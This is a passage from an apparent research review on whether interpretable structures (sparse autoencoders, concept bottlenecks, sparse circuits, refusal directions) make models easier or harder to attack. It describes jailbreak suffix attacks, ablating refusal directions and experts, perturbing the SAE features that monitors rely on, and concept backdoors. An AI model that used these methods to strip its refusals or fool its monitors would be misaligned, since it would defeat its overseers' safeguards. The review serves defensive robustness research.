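The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the size of the network. With two classes, $F$ rose by up to 100%, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single layer of 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

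These results are compatible with the earlier ones if adversarial training removes fragile features and also adds robust ones when the network has spare capacity. ImageNet's thousand classes require much of a ResNet18's capacity, which would explain why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition. The same may be true of GPT-2 Small, in which Elimadi found fewer active features after adversarial training. In a wide network with an easy task, extra features could provide redundancy without much interference.

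The measures also differ, because $F$ describes how evenly activation is spread over SAE features, not the angles between their directions. $F$ can double without any two features overlapping if the layer has plenty of spare dimensions. It also depends on the quality of the SAE, which may split one feature into several, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing values only between networks measured in the same way.

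Reduced overlap may instead be a by-product of robustness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training first discards non-robust features, and that the remaining features overlap less because the network has fewer to store. The discarded features did interfere more, on average, than those the network kept. But if this account is right, finding less superposition in robust networks is only weak evidence that superposition makes ordinary networks vulnerable.

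Settling the question would require reducing overlap in a trained network without making it wider or less accurate, then measuring both the overlap and the success of attacks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that nobody has yet shown that this is possible. It notes that the strongest test by Stevinson and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, and therefore more capacity. They also forced one class in a toy network to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. But reserving a dimension for one feature leaves less room for the others, so this result does not show that the whole network became safer.

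### Features with a single meaning

Even if a network's features overlap, a developer can train a classifier on a version of its activations in which each entry tends to respond to only one kind of thing. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) either applied an SAE to a finished network or used non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which trains the network from the start with outputs that cannot be negative, making them sparse. They then kept the features fixed and trained a linear classifier on images, some of which had wrong labels.

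The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training labels replaced at random | Ordinary features | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

At 90% noise, only a tenth of the images in each class have the correct label, but each wrong label appears on just under 1% of them. A classifier can therefore still learn the right answer if it does not fit the errors too closely, and features with a single meaning seem to help with that. The gains are large, but the test involved mistakes in the training labels, not images altered to fool the trained classifier.

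Zhang and colleagues also found gains when they added random noise to the images. This is closer to an attack, but random changes mostly cancel out. In the example with 401 features, randomly moving each of the other 400 up or down by 0.1 would typically change the measurement of the deciding feature by about 0.1. An attacker who chose each direction could change it by 2, so a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against an attack.

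### Passing a language model's activations through an SAE

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) ran a more direct test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. Without changing the language model's weights, they inserted a pretrained SAE into one layer, so that later layers received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This removed anything the SAE's few active features couldn't express.

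The attacks append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request so that the model answers it. One method, GCG, uses gradients to choose the tokens, while the other, BEAST, searches using the model's output probabilities. For both, the attacker had access to the SAE and optimized the suffix against the protected model. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, GCG's median success rate was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. BEAST's median was 19.35% without the SAE and 9.7% with it.

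Sparser reconstructions gave more protection against suffixes made for the unprotected model. On one version of Gemma 2, such suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 SAE features were active and 21.2% of the time when about 310 were. Protection also depended on the SAE's layer. With the SAE in layer 5, the suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time, but the model also answered 12.2% of harmful requests that had no suffix. With the SAE in layer 35, the suffixes succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 77.3% on the unprotected model.

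An earlier defence based on sparse activations gives reason for caution. It kept only the largest activations in an image classifier, and it also seemed to work until other researchers averaged the gradient over many nearby images. Saiyed and colleagues argue that their defence does not hide gradients, since gradients pass through the SAE, and the drop in BEAST's success supports them. But gradients that pass through an operation can still be a poor guide for an attack. With the SAE in place, GCG's gradients changed less from step to step and the attack made slower progress. Tripling the number of steps also raised the success rate of suffixes built against a protected Llama model from 24% to 64% when they were used on the unprotected one. The standard attack had evidently not reached its full strength, so the 19.05% figure may be too low.

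The benefit against ready-made jailbreak prompts depended on the method used to judge the answers. The prompts' average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when measured with one automated classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% with another. A simple check for refusal phrases showed no meaningful difference.

None of this shows that separating overlapping features protected the models. The SAE writes its reconstruction back into the same number of dimensions, where the feature directions still overlap. It may instead help by discarding information that the suffix relies on.

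### Attacks on the SAE itself

If a developer uses an SAE to monitor a model, an attacker can also target the SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to a prompt can substantially alter which SAE features are active. The model's own activations changed much less in the respects they tested. Simple classifiers trained on those activations could still detect, for example, whether a prompt was harmful or whether a film review was positive.

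The SAE features were unstable even without an attacker. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of most active features by about 30%, although it did not switch on or off the individual features that Li and colleagues had chosen in advance. Sparsity may contribute to this instability because an SAE keeps only features that pass a threshold or rank among the strongest, so a slight change in activation can remove one feature from the set and add another.

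Better training may reduce the problem. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced tokens while training SAEs, so that the SAEs relied less on words that usually occur together. The resulting features worked better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but that test did not involve an attacker.

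## Models that decide through a few named concepts

Sparse autoencoders help researchers find readable features in an already trained model, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has them built in. A CBM first converts its input into concepts that people have chosen, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then bases its decision on those concepts. CBMs are therefore the most direct test of whether deciding through a short list of readable concepts makes a model easier to attack.

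### From an image to concepts to a class

In the first stage, a neural network $g$ gives an input $x$ a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each of $k$ concepts. In the second, a simple classifier $f$, often linear, turns those scores into a class, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Developers need training examples labeled with both the concepts and the class. In sequential training, they fit the concept stage first and keep it fixed while fitting the class stage. In joint training, they fit both at once, which tends to make class predictions more accurate and concept predictions less accurate.

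The named concepts explain the model's decision less completely than they appear to. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews evidence that concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem called leakage. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also sometimes report a concept even when researchers have covered the part of the image that would show it.

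An attacker can change the concept scores indirectly by altering the image, or directly by editing them. Anyone who can submit an image can alter it first, but editing the scores requires write access to the running model. Someone with that access can usually overwrite the predicted class too, so the concept layer is a separate weakness mainly where people are allowed to edit concepts but not the output. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are often designed to allow this. For example, a doctor who sees that the model has misread an X-ray can correct the concept, and the second stage then predicts the class again.

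Attackers with access to training have more options. Sinha and Zhang describe backdoor attacks in which a planted combination of concepts makes the model predict a class the attacker chose. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, manipulated a different kind of interpretable model, which explains its decisions by pointing to similar parts of reference images. They replaced the bird references with pictures of cars, and the model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. A CBM is harder to manipulate this way because human labels fix what each concept should mean.

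Two small classifiers show why it matters whether an attacker edits the concepts directly or alters the image. One uses a single concept $c$ and scores $2c - 1$. The other uses twenty concepts and scores a tenth of their sum, minus 1. Both score 1 when every concept is fully present. An attacker who can edit the concepts needs to switch off one to make the first score negative and eleven to make the second negative. But an altered image that halves every concept's value brings both scores to zero.

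### A minimal change larger than any possible change

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied edits to the concept scores and proposed a defence called SPECTRA. If the second stage is linear, the smallest $\ell_2$ change that lifts class $t$ above the current class $y$ is

$$\frac{\text{margin between } y \text{ and } t}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2},$$

where $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the weights that the two classes put on the concepts. This is the earlier formula for linear models, with concepts in place of input features. SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger minimal change. Sridhar tested it on 15 species from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, using all 312 of its labelled concepts.

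| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Reported minimal change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

Sridhar reports in the abstract that the defence raises the minimal change from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but those two results come from different rows of the table. In the row where the minimal change is 4,249.58, accuracy was more than ten points below the baseline.

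The larger figure, 4,250, also can't be the distance an attacker has to cover. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If changing the class took a change of 4,250, no valid list of scores could change it, and the model would give every bird the same name. With 15 species in roughly equal numbers, it would then be right about 7% of the time, but its actual accuracy is 61.6%.

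Sridhar calls the figure a "relative" norm without defining it, and the attack formulas place no limits on the scores. One formula also makes the target class beat all 14 others by exactly the same amount, which is more than an attacker needs. The required change can become very large if training makes the weights of some classes nearly a combination of the others, and this may partly explain the figure.

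Even the possible distance, 14.30, is somewhat suspicious because it is equivalent to completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts. Any photograph that the model assigns to another species has a list of scores that changes the class, so the minimal change can be no larger than the distance to the nearest such list. Sridhar does not report those distances.

Sridhar also did not measure how often attacks on images succeed. The paper includes two altered photographs that fool the undefended model but not the defended one. Sridhar also proves that concept-level protection carries over to images: if the first stage has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving the concept scores by $s$ takes an image change of at least $s/L$. The proof is correct, but $L$ may be larger in the defended model, and Sridhar did not measure it. The results therefore give little reason to think that SPECTRA makes a CBM much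 harder to fool with an altered photograph.

### Wrong descriptions and wrong decisions

Two studies that did attack images seem to disagree about CBMs. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) looked for small $\ell_\infty$ changes to an image that would alter the predicted concepts but not the predicted class. On CUB, they erased 66% of the targeted concepts in a jointly trained CBM and 56% in a sequentially trained one. When they removed and added concepts at once, the lists of predicted concepts before and after the attack overlapped little. In the joint model, only about 20% of the concepts in either list were in both.

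Such an attack can do harm even though the decision stays the same. Sinha and colleagues also tested a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. An attacker could make it report large bone spurs that aren't there, and a doctor who trusted the description might treat them. Adversarial training aimed at the concepts cut the erasure rate considerably, to 23% on CUB and 1% on the X-rays.

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models still predicted the correct class under attack. On CUB, an ordinary network was more accurate than the CBMs on unaltered images and under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size up to 0.001. Under larger attacks, the sequential CBM was most accurate. At 0.005, its accuracy was 10.7 percentage points above the ordinary network's and 9 points above the joint CBM's. If pixel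 values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is a little over 1/255, far below the 8/255 common in other tests.

These findings are compatible, because a model can predict a bird's concepts wrongly and still classify the bird correctly. Sinha and colleagues allowed only attacks that left the predicted class unchanged, so their success rates don't measure how easily an attack can change the class. Both studies found sequential training safer than joint training. This is probably because joint training lets the concept scores pick up any pattern that helps predict the class, including ones that are easy to alter.

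Rasheed and colleagues argue that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation and so must make the output less sensitive to the input. They write the CBM's gradient as the product of the gradients of its two stages and conclude that it is smaller than an ordinary network's. But the ordinary network in their experiments had the same two parts and differed only in its training. Its gradient is therefore the same kind of product, and they assume, without showing, that the CBM's is smaller.

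The advantage also disappeared after adversarial training, when the ordinary network beat the CBMs on CUB by about 9%. It also held up better against two kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. A fixed list of concepts may limit what a model can learn from attacked examples, because the model can't switch to a more robust feature that isn't on the list. On handwritten digits, the CBMs' accuracy under attack rose and fell with no steady trend as the number of concepts grew.

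### Matched models under two kinds of change

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a CBM built on the same network. The researchers made their test images with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Partway through, the generator represents the picture as a set of named concepts. The researchers could change either the latent code, which alters the picture without targeting any particular concept, or the concepts themselves. Both classifiers received only the finished picture, and the researchers did not edit the CBM's own concept scores, so "concept space" here refers to the generator's concepts.

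Random changes affected the two models similarly. On CUB, the CBM changed its prediction slightly more often than the ordinary classifier at all nine settings tested, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, only the difference with five of 15 concepts flipped remained statistically significant. In that setting, the CBM changed its prediction 80.1% of the time and the ordinary classifier 77.7%. Even this result may be less certain than it looks, because the five samples behind it could share images. On RIVAL-10, which has ten broad categories and 18 concepts, both models almost always kept their predictions unless many concepts changed.

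Changes chosen by a gradient-based attack on the whole system, including the generator, produced a clearer pattern. The table shows how many of the generated bird pictures each model still classified the same way under this attack.

| What the attacker changes | Attack size | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
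| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM was more robust to changes in the latent code and less robust to changes in the concepts, as one would expect of a model that ignores much of the image and relies heavily on the rest. The 3-point gap in the last row is weak evidence, though, because it amounts to six images if the sample was 200, as in the other tests.

A changed prediction isn't always a mistake. The reference label was the one both models gave before the attack, and a bird with five traits changed may look like another species. In that case, the more sensitive model could be the better one.

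Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks help most when classes resemble one another, but in their test on similar classes, whether the bottleneck helped depended on the network design. They added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10 and applied moderate random noise to the latent code. With ResNet-50, the CBM changed its prediction 7.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier 9.9%. With DenseNet-161, the CBM changed its prediction 12.2% of the time and the ordinary classifier 9.1%.

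### Certificates that count concepts

The same setup makes it possible to certify that a prediction will not change when up to a certain number of concepts are flipped. Zhang and colleagues flipped each of the generator's concepts with probability $\rho$, classified the resulting picture, and took the most common label over 1,000 repetitions. The method resembles randomized ablation, except that it flips concepts instead of hiding them.

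Suppose there are two classes and $\rho = 0.1$. Any given concept keeps its original value in 90% of the samples. If an attacker flips it beforehand, it has its original value in only 10%. In the worst case, all the votes against the winning class come from samples in which that concept was reversed. A class with 94.4% of the votes would then win every sample with the original value and 44.4% of the others. After the attack, its share would be

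$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.444 = 0.5,$$

so it needs more than 94.4% to be safe from a single flip.

Few bird pictures come close to that, since one random flip changed the ordinary classifier's prediction 43% of the time. At $\rho = 0.1$, the average certificate on CUB was 0.002 flips for the ordinary classifier and 0.001 for the CBM, so almost no prediction had a guarantee against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, the average was about 1.8 flips for both models, and about 3 at $\rho = 0.2$, so the task mattered far more than whether the model had a bottleneck.

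On CUB, the ordinary classifier had slightly larger certified radii than the CBM for $\ell_2$ changes to the latent code, averaging 0.103 compared with 0.092 at a medium noise level. But the CBM still did better under actual attacks on the latent code, even when both models were smoothed, with 33.5% of its predictions unchanged at size 0.03, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary classifier. The certificates do not cover changes to pixels or direct edits to a CBM's concept scores.

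### When several concepts would have to be wrong

A CBM can tolerate wrong concepts if its classes differ in enough of them. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, built a model on this principle, much as an error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message. If any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, then a description with up to

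$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes is still closer to the right class than to any other. When $d = 5$, the model can afford two mistakes.

The method starts from a CBM that estimates the probability of every possible description and works out which class each one implies. A no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash. If an attack changes the predicted colour to blue, the model gives most weight to a blue, round sign with a slash, which matches no known class well. The improved version treats every description within $r$ mistakes of a class as evidence for that class, so the blue sign still counts as no entry.

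Chen and Zhao tested this on images of five handwritten digits, where each digit was an attribute and the task was to predict the sum. They allowed only combinations in which any two differed in all five digits. When an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.11 targeted one digit, accuracy stayed above 80% with the improved version but fell below 40% with the original, although both classified over 99% of unaltered images correctly. Few real tasks have classes that differ in every attribute. The attacks also aimed to make the model predict attributes incorrectly, and an attack designed to change the final decision might reduce accuracy further.

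The traffic sign classes differed in at least three attributes, so one wrong attribute should not have changed the predicted class, but an attack on a single attribute often made several wrong. Diamond-shaped signs in this dataset were always white, so the network may have learned to infer the colour from the shape. Under larger attacks, both versions lost most of their advantage over an ordinary CBM. Training on images in which one randomly chosen attribute was attacked made the attributes less dependent on each other and restored much of the advantage.

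The number of concepts in a concept bottleneck model is a poor guide to its security. The bottleneck can make the predicted class less sensitive to parts of the image that the concepts leave out, but the prediction then depends on how reliably the first stage recognizes the concepts. Extra concepts protect the prediction only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. Twenty concepts that the network recognizes from the same patch of feathers may offer little more protection than one.

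## Language-model behaviours that sit in a few components

Unlike concept bottleneck models, ordinary language models have no built-in list of concepts, but some of their behaviours still depend on a tiny share of their components. Disrupting those components may be enough to break the behaviour. Someone who can edit the model can disable them directly, but someone who can only write prompts has to find text that makes them work incorrectly, which may be much harder. Most experiments have measured the damage from editing the model, although prompt attacks matter more for a model that the public can reach only through chat.

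### Removing a component to see what breaks

Researchers find out what a component does by ablating it, or removing its contribution, and seeing what changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. Later layers may never have received a zero there, so some of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes only the information specific to the current text.

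A circuit can pass one ablation test and fail another. Faithfulness, which Elimadi measured in GPT-2 Small, asks whether the circuit can do the task when everything else is ablated. Completeness asks whether the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

$$\frac{m_{\text{without circuit}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}},$$

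where $m$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose $m$ is 5 normally, 0 with everything ablated and 4 with only the circuit ablated. The result is 0.8, so other components can do most of the work. A perfectly complete circuit gets 0, because removing it does as much harm as removing everything. A low value therefore means that the behaviour has little redundancy.

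### Transformers trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training progressed, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. This left each unit with few connections, which made it much easier to trace.

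They tested the models on 20 simple two-choice tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a fixed level of performance with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

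Gao and colleagues then ablated only the circuit, and performance on the tasks collapsed. Removing a larger circuit did only slightly more damage than removing a small one, so the rest of the model had no adequate backup.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. They deleted one weight at a time, and another language model wrote short descriptions of the text where the deletion mattered. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured what share of the lost performance came back (the recovery). Then they restored it everywhere else instead (the inverse). The score is

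$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse}).$$

A description scores 0.8 if restoring the weight where the description applies recovers 90% of the loss and restoring it elsewhere recovers 20%. A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its description applied to at most half of the text and reliably averaged at least 0.75 on ten fresh samples. In the OpenAI model, 15.0% of the non-zero weights passed. In a separate pair of models with the same design, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense model. That pair is the fairest comparison because the OpenAI model was trained and tested on code.

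Single weights also mattered more in the sparse models. Many changed the average prediction loss by at least 0.0001 when deleted individually, and roughly a quarter of these were robustly interpretable. The dense models had hardly any weights with an effect that large. These effects are tiny when averaged over a whole body of text, but they could be much larger on the few words where a weight is in use.

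### Fooling a bracket counter

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of weight-sparse transformers on adversarial inputs. The nearest thing is two hand-made examples from Gao and colleagues. One of the 20 tasks is to close a list in Python, with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough.

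Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when open brackets average more than 0.15 per token, and with one otherwise. A ten-token flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1, and a ten-token nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a code comment with three stray open brackets could bring the flat list to four in 16 tokens, or 0.25, and the model would close it with two brackets instead of one. Stretching the nested list to 40 tokens would lower its average to 0.05, and the model would close it with one instead of two.

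Both tricks worked on the real model. The second also worked on dense models of similar ability, so the poor counting method it exploits does not depend on sparse weights. Two examples on one task cannot show whether sparse models are easier to fool in general.

The answer may matter little in practice for now, because Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect such models to become as capable as the best models. It matters more whether ordinary models also concentrate their behaviour in a few components.

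### Concentration in ordinary models

At least on simple tasks, language-model behaviours depend on a small number of components. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". About 200 of the roughly 460,000 neurons in the layers they examined were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The task also needs attention heads, which this count leaves out. Removing a small circuit can therefore cause severe damage even in models without sparse weights.

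The size of a circuit depends partly on how researchers divide the network. When Arora and colleagues counted the entries of each layer's output instead of the neurons inside it, circuits for the same behaviour came out about 100 times larger. A behaviour that looks spread out in one set of units may be concentrated in another, and an attacker can choose which set to use.

An even smaller set of neurons strongly influences whether a model judges a statement true or false. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired true and false statements that differed in a single fact. In each of four models, they found one or two "core" neurons and replaced their values with those from the other statement in the pair. The table shows each model's preference for the correct verdict, summed over the two statements in a pair.

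| Model | Core neurons | Normal preference | After the swap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

A preference that loses more than half its strength to one or two neurons is highly concentrated. Yet every figure after the swap is still positive, so on average the models still favoured the correct verdict even when their most important neurons pushed towards the wrong one. Those neurons are a weak point, but the verdict also depends on other parts of the model.

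### Self-repair

Ablating a component of a language model often does less damage than the component's normal contribution would suggest, because later components change their output and partly compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in models recalling facts. They were surprised because models don't lose components in normal use, so the backup seems to waste parameters. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in several models on ordinary text, but it was noisy and incomplete, and its strength varied between attention heads.

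Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on to make the repair. In their account, some later units oppose the core neurons all the time, and an ablation merely releases that opposition. To test this, they varied the core's signal in steps instead of deleting it. They called the strength of the signal $\lambda$, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no information about the verdict and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. If a later unit worked as an emergency backup, its contribution should stay flat until the signal had dropped far enough and then rise. Instead, it followed a straight line,

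$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the core. A unit with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight.

Suppose the core contributes $10\lambda$ to the correct verdict and a counterweight contributes $-3\lambda$, for a total of $7\lambda$. Removing the core's signal also stops the counterweight, so the total falls to 0. That fall is $3\lambda$ smaller than the core's contribution because the counterweight is no longer subtracting, though the difference looks like repair.

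Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the response at values in between fairly well. They had picked units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. But in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on choosing between two names followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

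If this account is right, self-repair is weaker protection than it appears, because a counterweight reduces the effect of losing a signal but doesn't hold a second copy of it. The counterweight should also reduce the effect when a prompt weakens the signal, since it responds to the signal's strength whatever the cause. However, Ahmad and colleagues changed the neurons directly and did not test adversarial prompts.

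### Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and this behaviour appears to have less redundancy than factual judgements do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in each model's activations was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models they studied.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering a model along any of them has almost the same effect on how often it refuses. The choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. Many parts contribute to refusal, but there is little redundancy, as in the alarm that needs all hundred thermometers to read hot.

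In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *SAFEX* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in one Qwen model cut its refusal rate by 22%. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) studied three other models and concluded that refusal is unevenly distributed across experts and layers and has no single mechanism. It also found that how often an expert handles harmful prompts is a poor predictor of where the refusal signal is strongest. Both results are consistent with a few experts mattering far more than most without controlling refusal by themselves.

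### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Refusal may be concentrated partly because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures concentration by the stable rank of a matrix,

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2},$$

which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if every row lies along one direction and 4 if the rows are spread equally over four directions at right angles. For a matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, it is simply 1 divided by the share of the most common token. If every refusal starts with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. Labunets argues that the training updates inherit some of this spread and pass it on to the model's activations.

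Labunets trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, then compared those that refused at about the same rate. With more openings, the refusal signal was more spread out, and removing its main direction weakened refusal less. Labunets tested only one small model and removed only one direction, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

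*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a related method that trains models to answer harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. Three models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests after a similar edit.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, built redundancy into how models refuse. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction the model was relying on to refuse, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. They also trained it to keep answering harmless requests as before. They compared the method with four other defences on five models, using six kinds of jailbreak prompt, three of which they optimized against each defended model.

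| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Several refusal directions (Coalson and Hong) | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| Extra refusal training | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Latent adversarial training, which trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations, defended against jailbreaks nearly as well as Coalson and Hong's method, without aiming for several directions. The gap of 0.44 percentage points was not statistically significant. Coalson and Hong's method had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, which the models refused less often. But on one model, a single kind of jailbreak still succeeded against it 21.5% of the time.

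Ten rounds do not seem to have produced ten working backups. In Llama 3 8B, the first five directions were active on harmful prompts, but the last five were barely active. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model learned in the later rounds to refuse in ways that a single direction cannot describe.

### Does damage by editing predict damage through prompts?

A component that is easy to disable by editing a model's internals may be hard to affect through its inputs, like the mean temperature in the hundred-thermometer alarm. Prompts do seem to affect the component that controls refusal. Coalson and Hong found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tested reduced activity along the main refusal direction, by up to 83%. However, this reduction could be a side effect of whatever makes the jailbreaks work.

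Their comparison with a weaker version of their training is better evidence. The weaker version blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones and was under less pressure to learn independent ways of refusing. When they removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, the model trained with the full method complied with 1% of harmful requests, while the one trained with the weaker version complied with 97%. On Gemma 2 2B, jailbreak prompts succeeded about five times as often against the weaker version. Redundancy thus seems to have protected against jailbreak prompts as well as edits, though the two measurements come from different models.

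Che and colleagues looked for the same link across 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. They attacked each version through its inputs and by tampering with its weights or activations. Versions that were more vulnerable to several kinds of tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. On 64 of the 65, the better of two tampering methods recovered at least as much of the forgotten knowledge as the best of five input attacks. The correlations were weaker for input attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team, and the better of the two tampering methods did at least as well as those attacks on 60 versions.

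The link was less clear for refusal. Across nine models, eight trained to refuse more robustly, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering and their five input attacks. Nine models are too few to rule out a correlation, and tampering did correlate well with another attack, carried out over several turns of conversation. All the models in both experiments are derived from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may not hold for other model families.

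Even where the correlation holds, it allows many exceptions. Input attacks recovered almost none of the knowledge that several of the models had been trained to forget, but tampering recovered most of it. *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested 21 models with published weights and found that current defences of this kind largely fail against people who can alter the model. A defence may therefore be useful while the developer keeps the weights private, but offer very little protection if they leak.

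None of these tampering methods removed a known circuit, so they test the effect of concentration only indirectly. A more direct experiment would train sparse and dense models to the same ability, measure how much performance each loses on a task when its circuit for that task is ablated, and then attack both through their inputs on the same task. OpenAI has published the weights and circuits of its sparse models, so outside researchers could start with those.

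## Whether legibility for overseers also helps attackers

A legible model may be easier to attack because it relies on few features, or because attackers know more about it. Publishing a model's circuits, as OpenAI did, affects only the second risk, since it doesn't change the model. Suppose two companies run the same spam filter, which checks for three words, and one company publishes the words. The smallest edit that gets a given message through is the same for both filters. A spammer can work out that edit from the published words, but without them has to find it by trial and error.

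### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key should be secret, because a key is short and easy to replace. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, its owners can choose a new key and keep using the same cipher.

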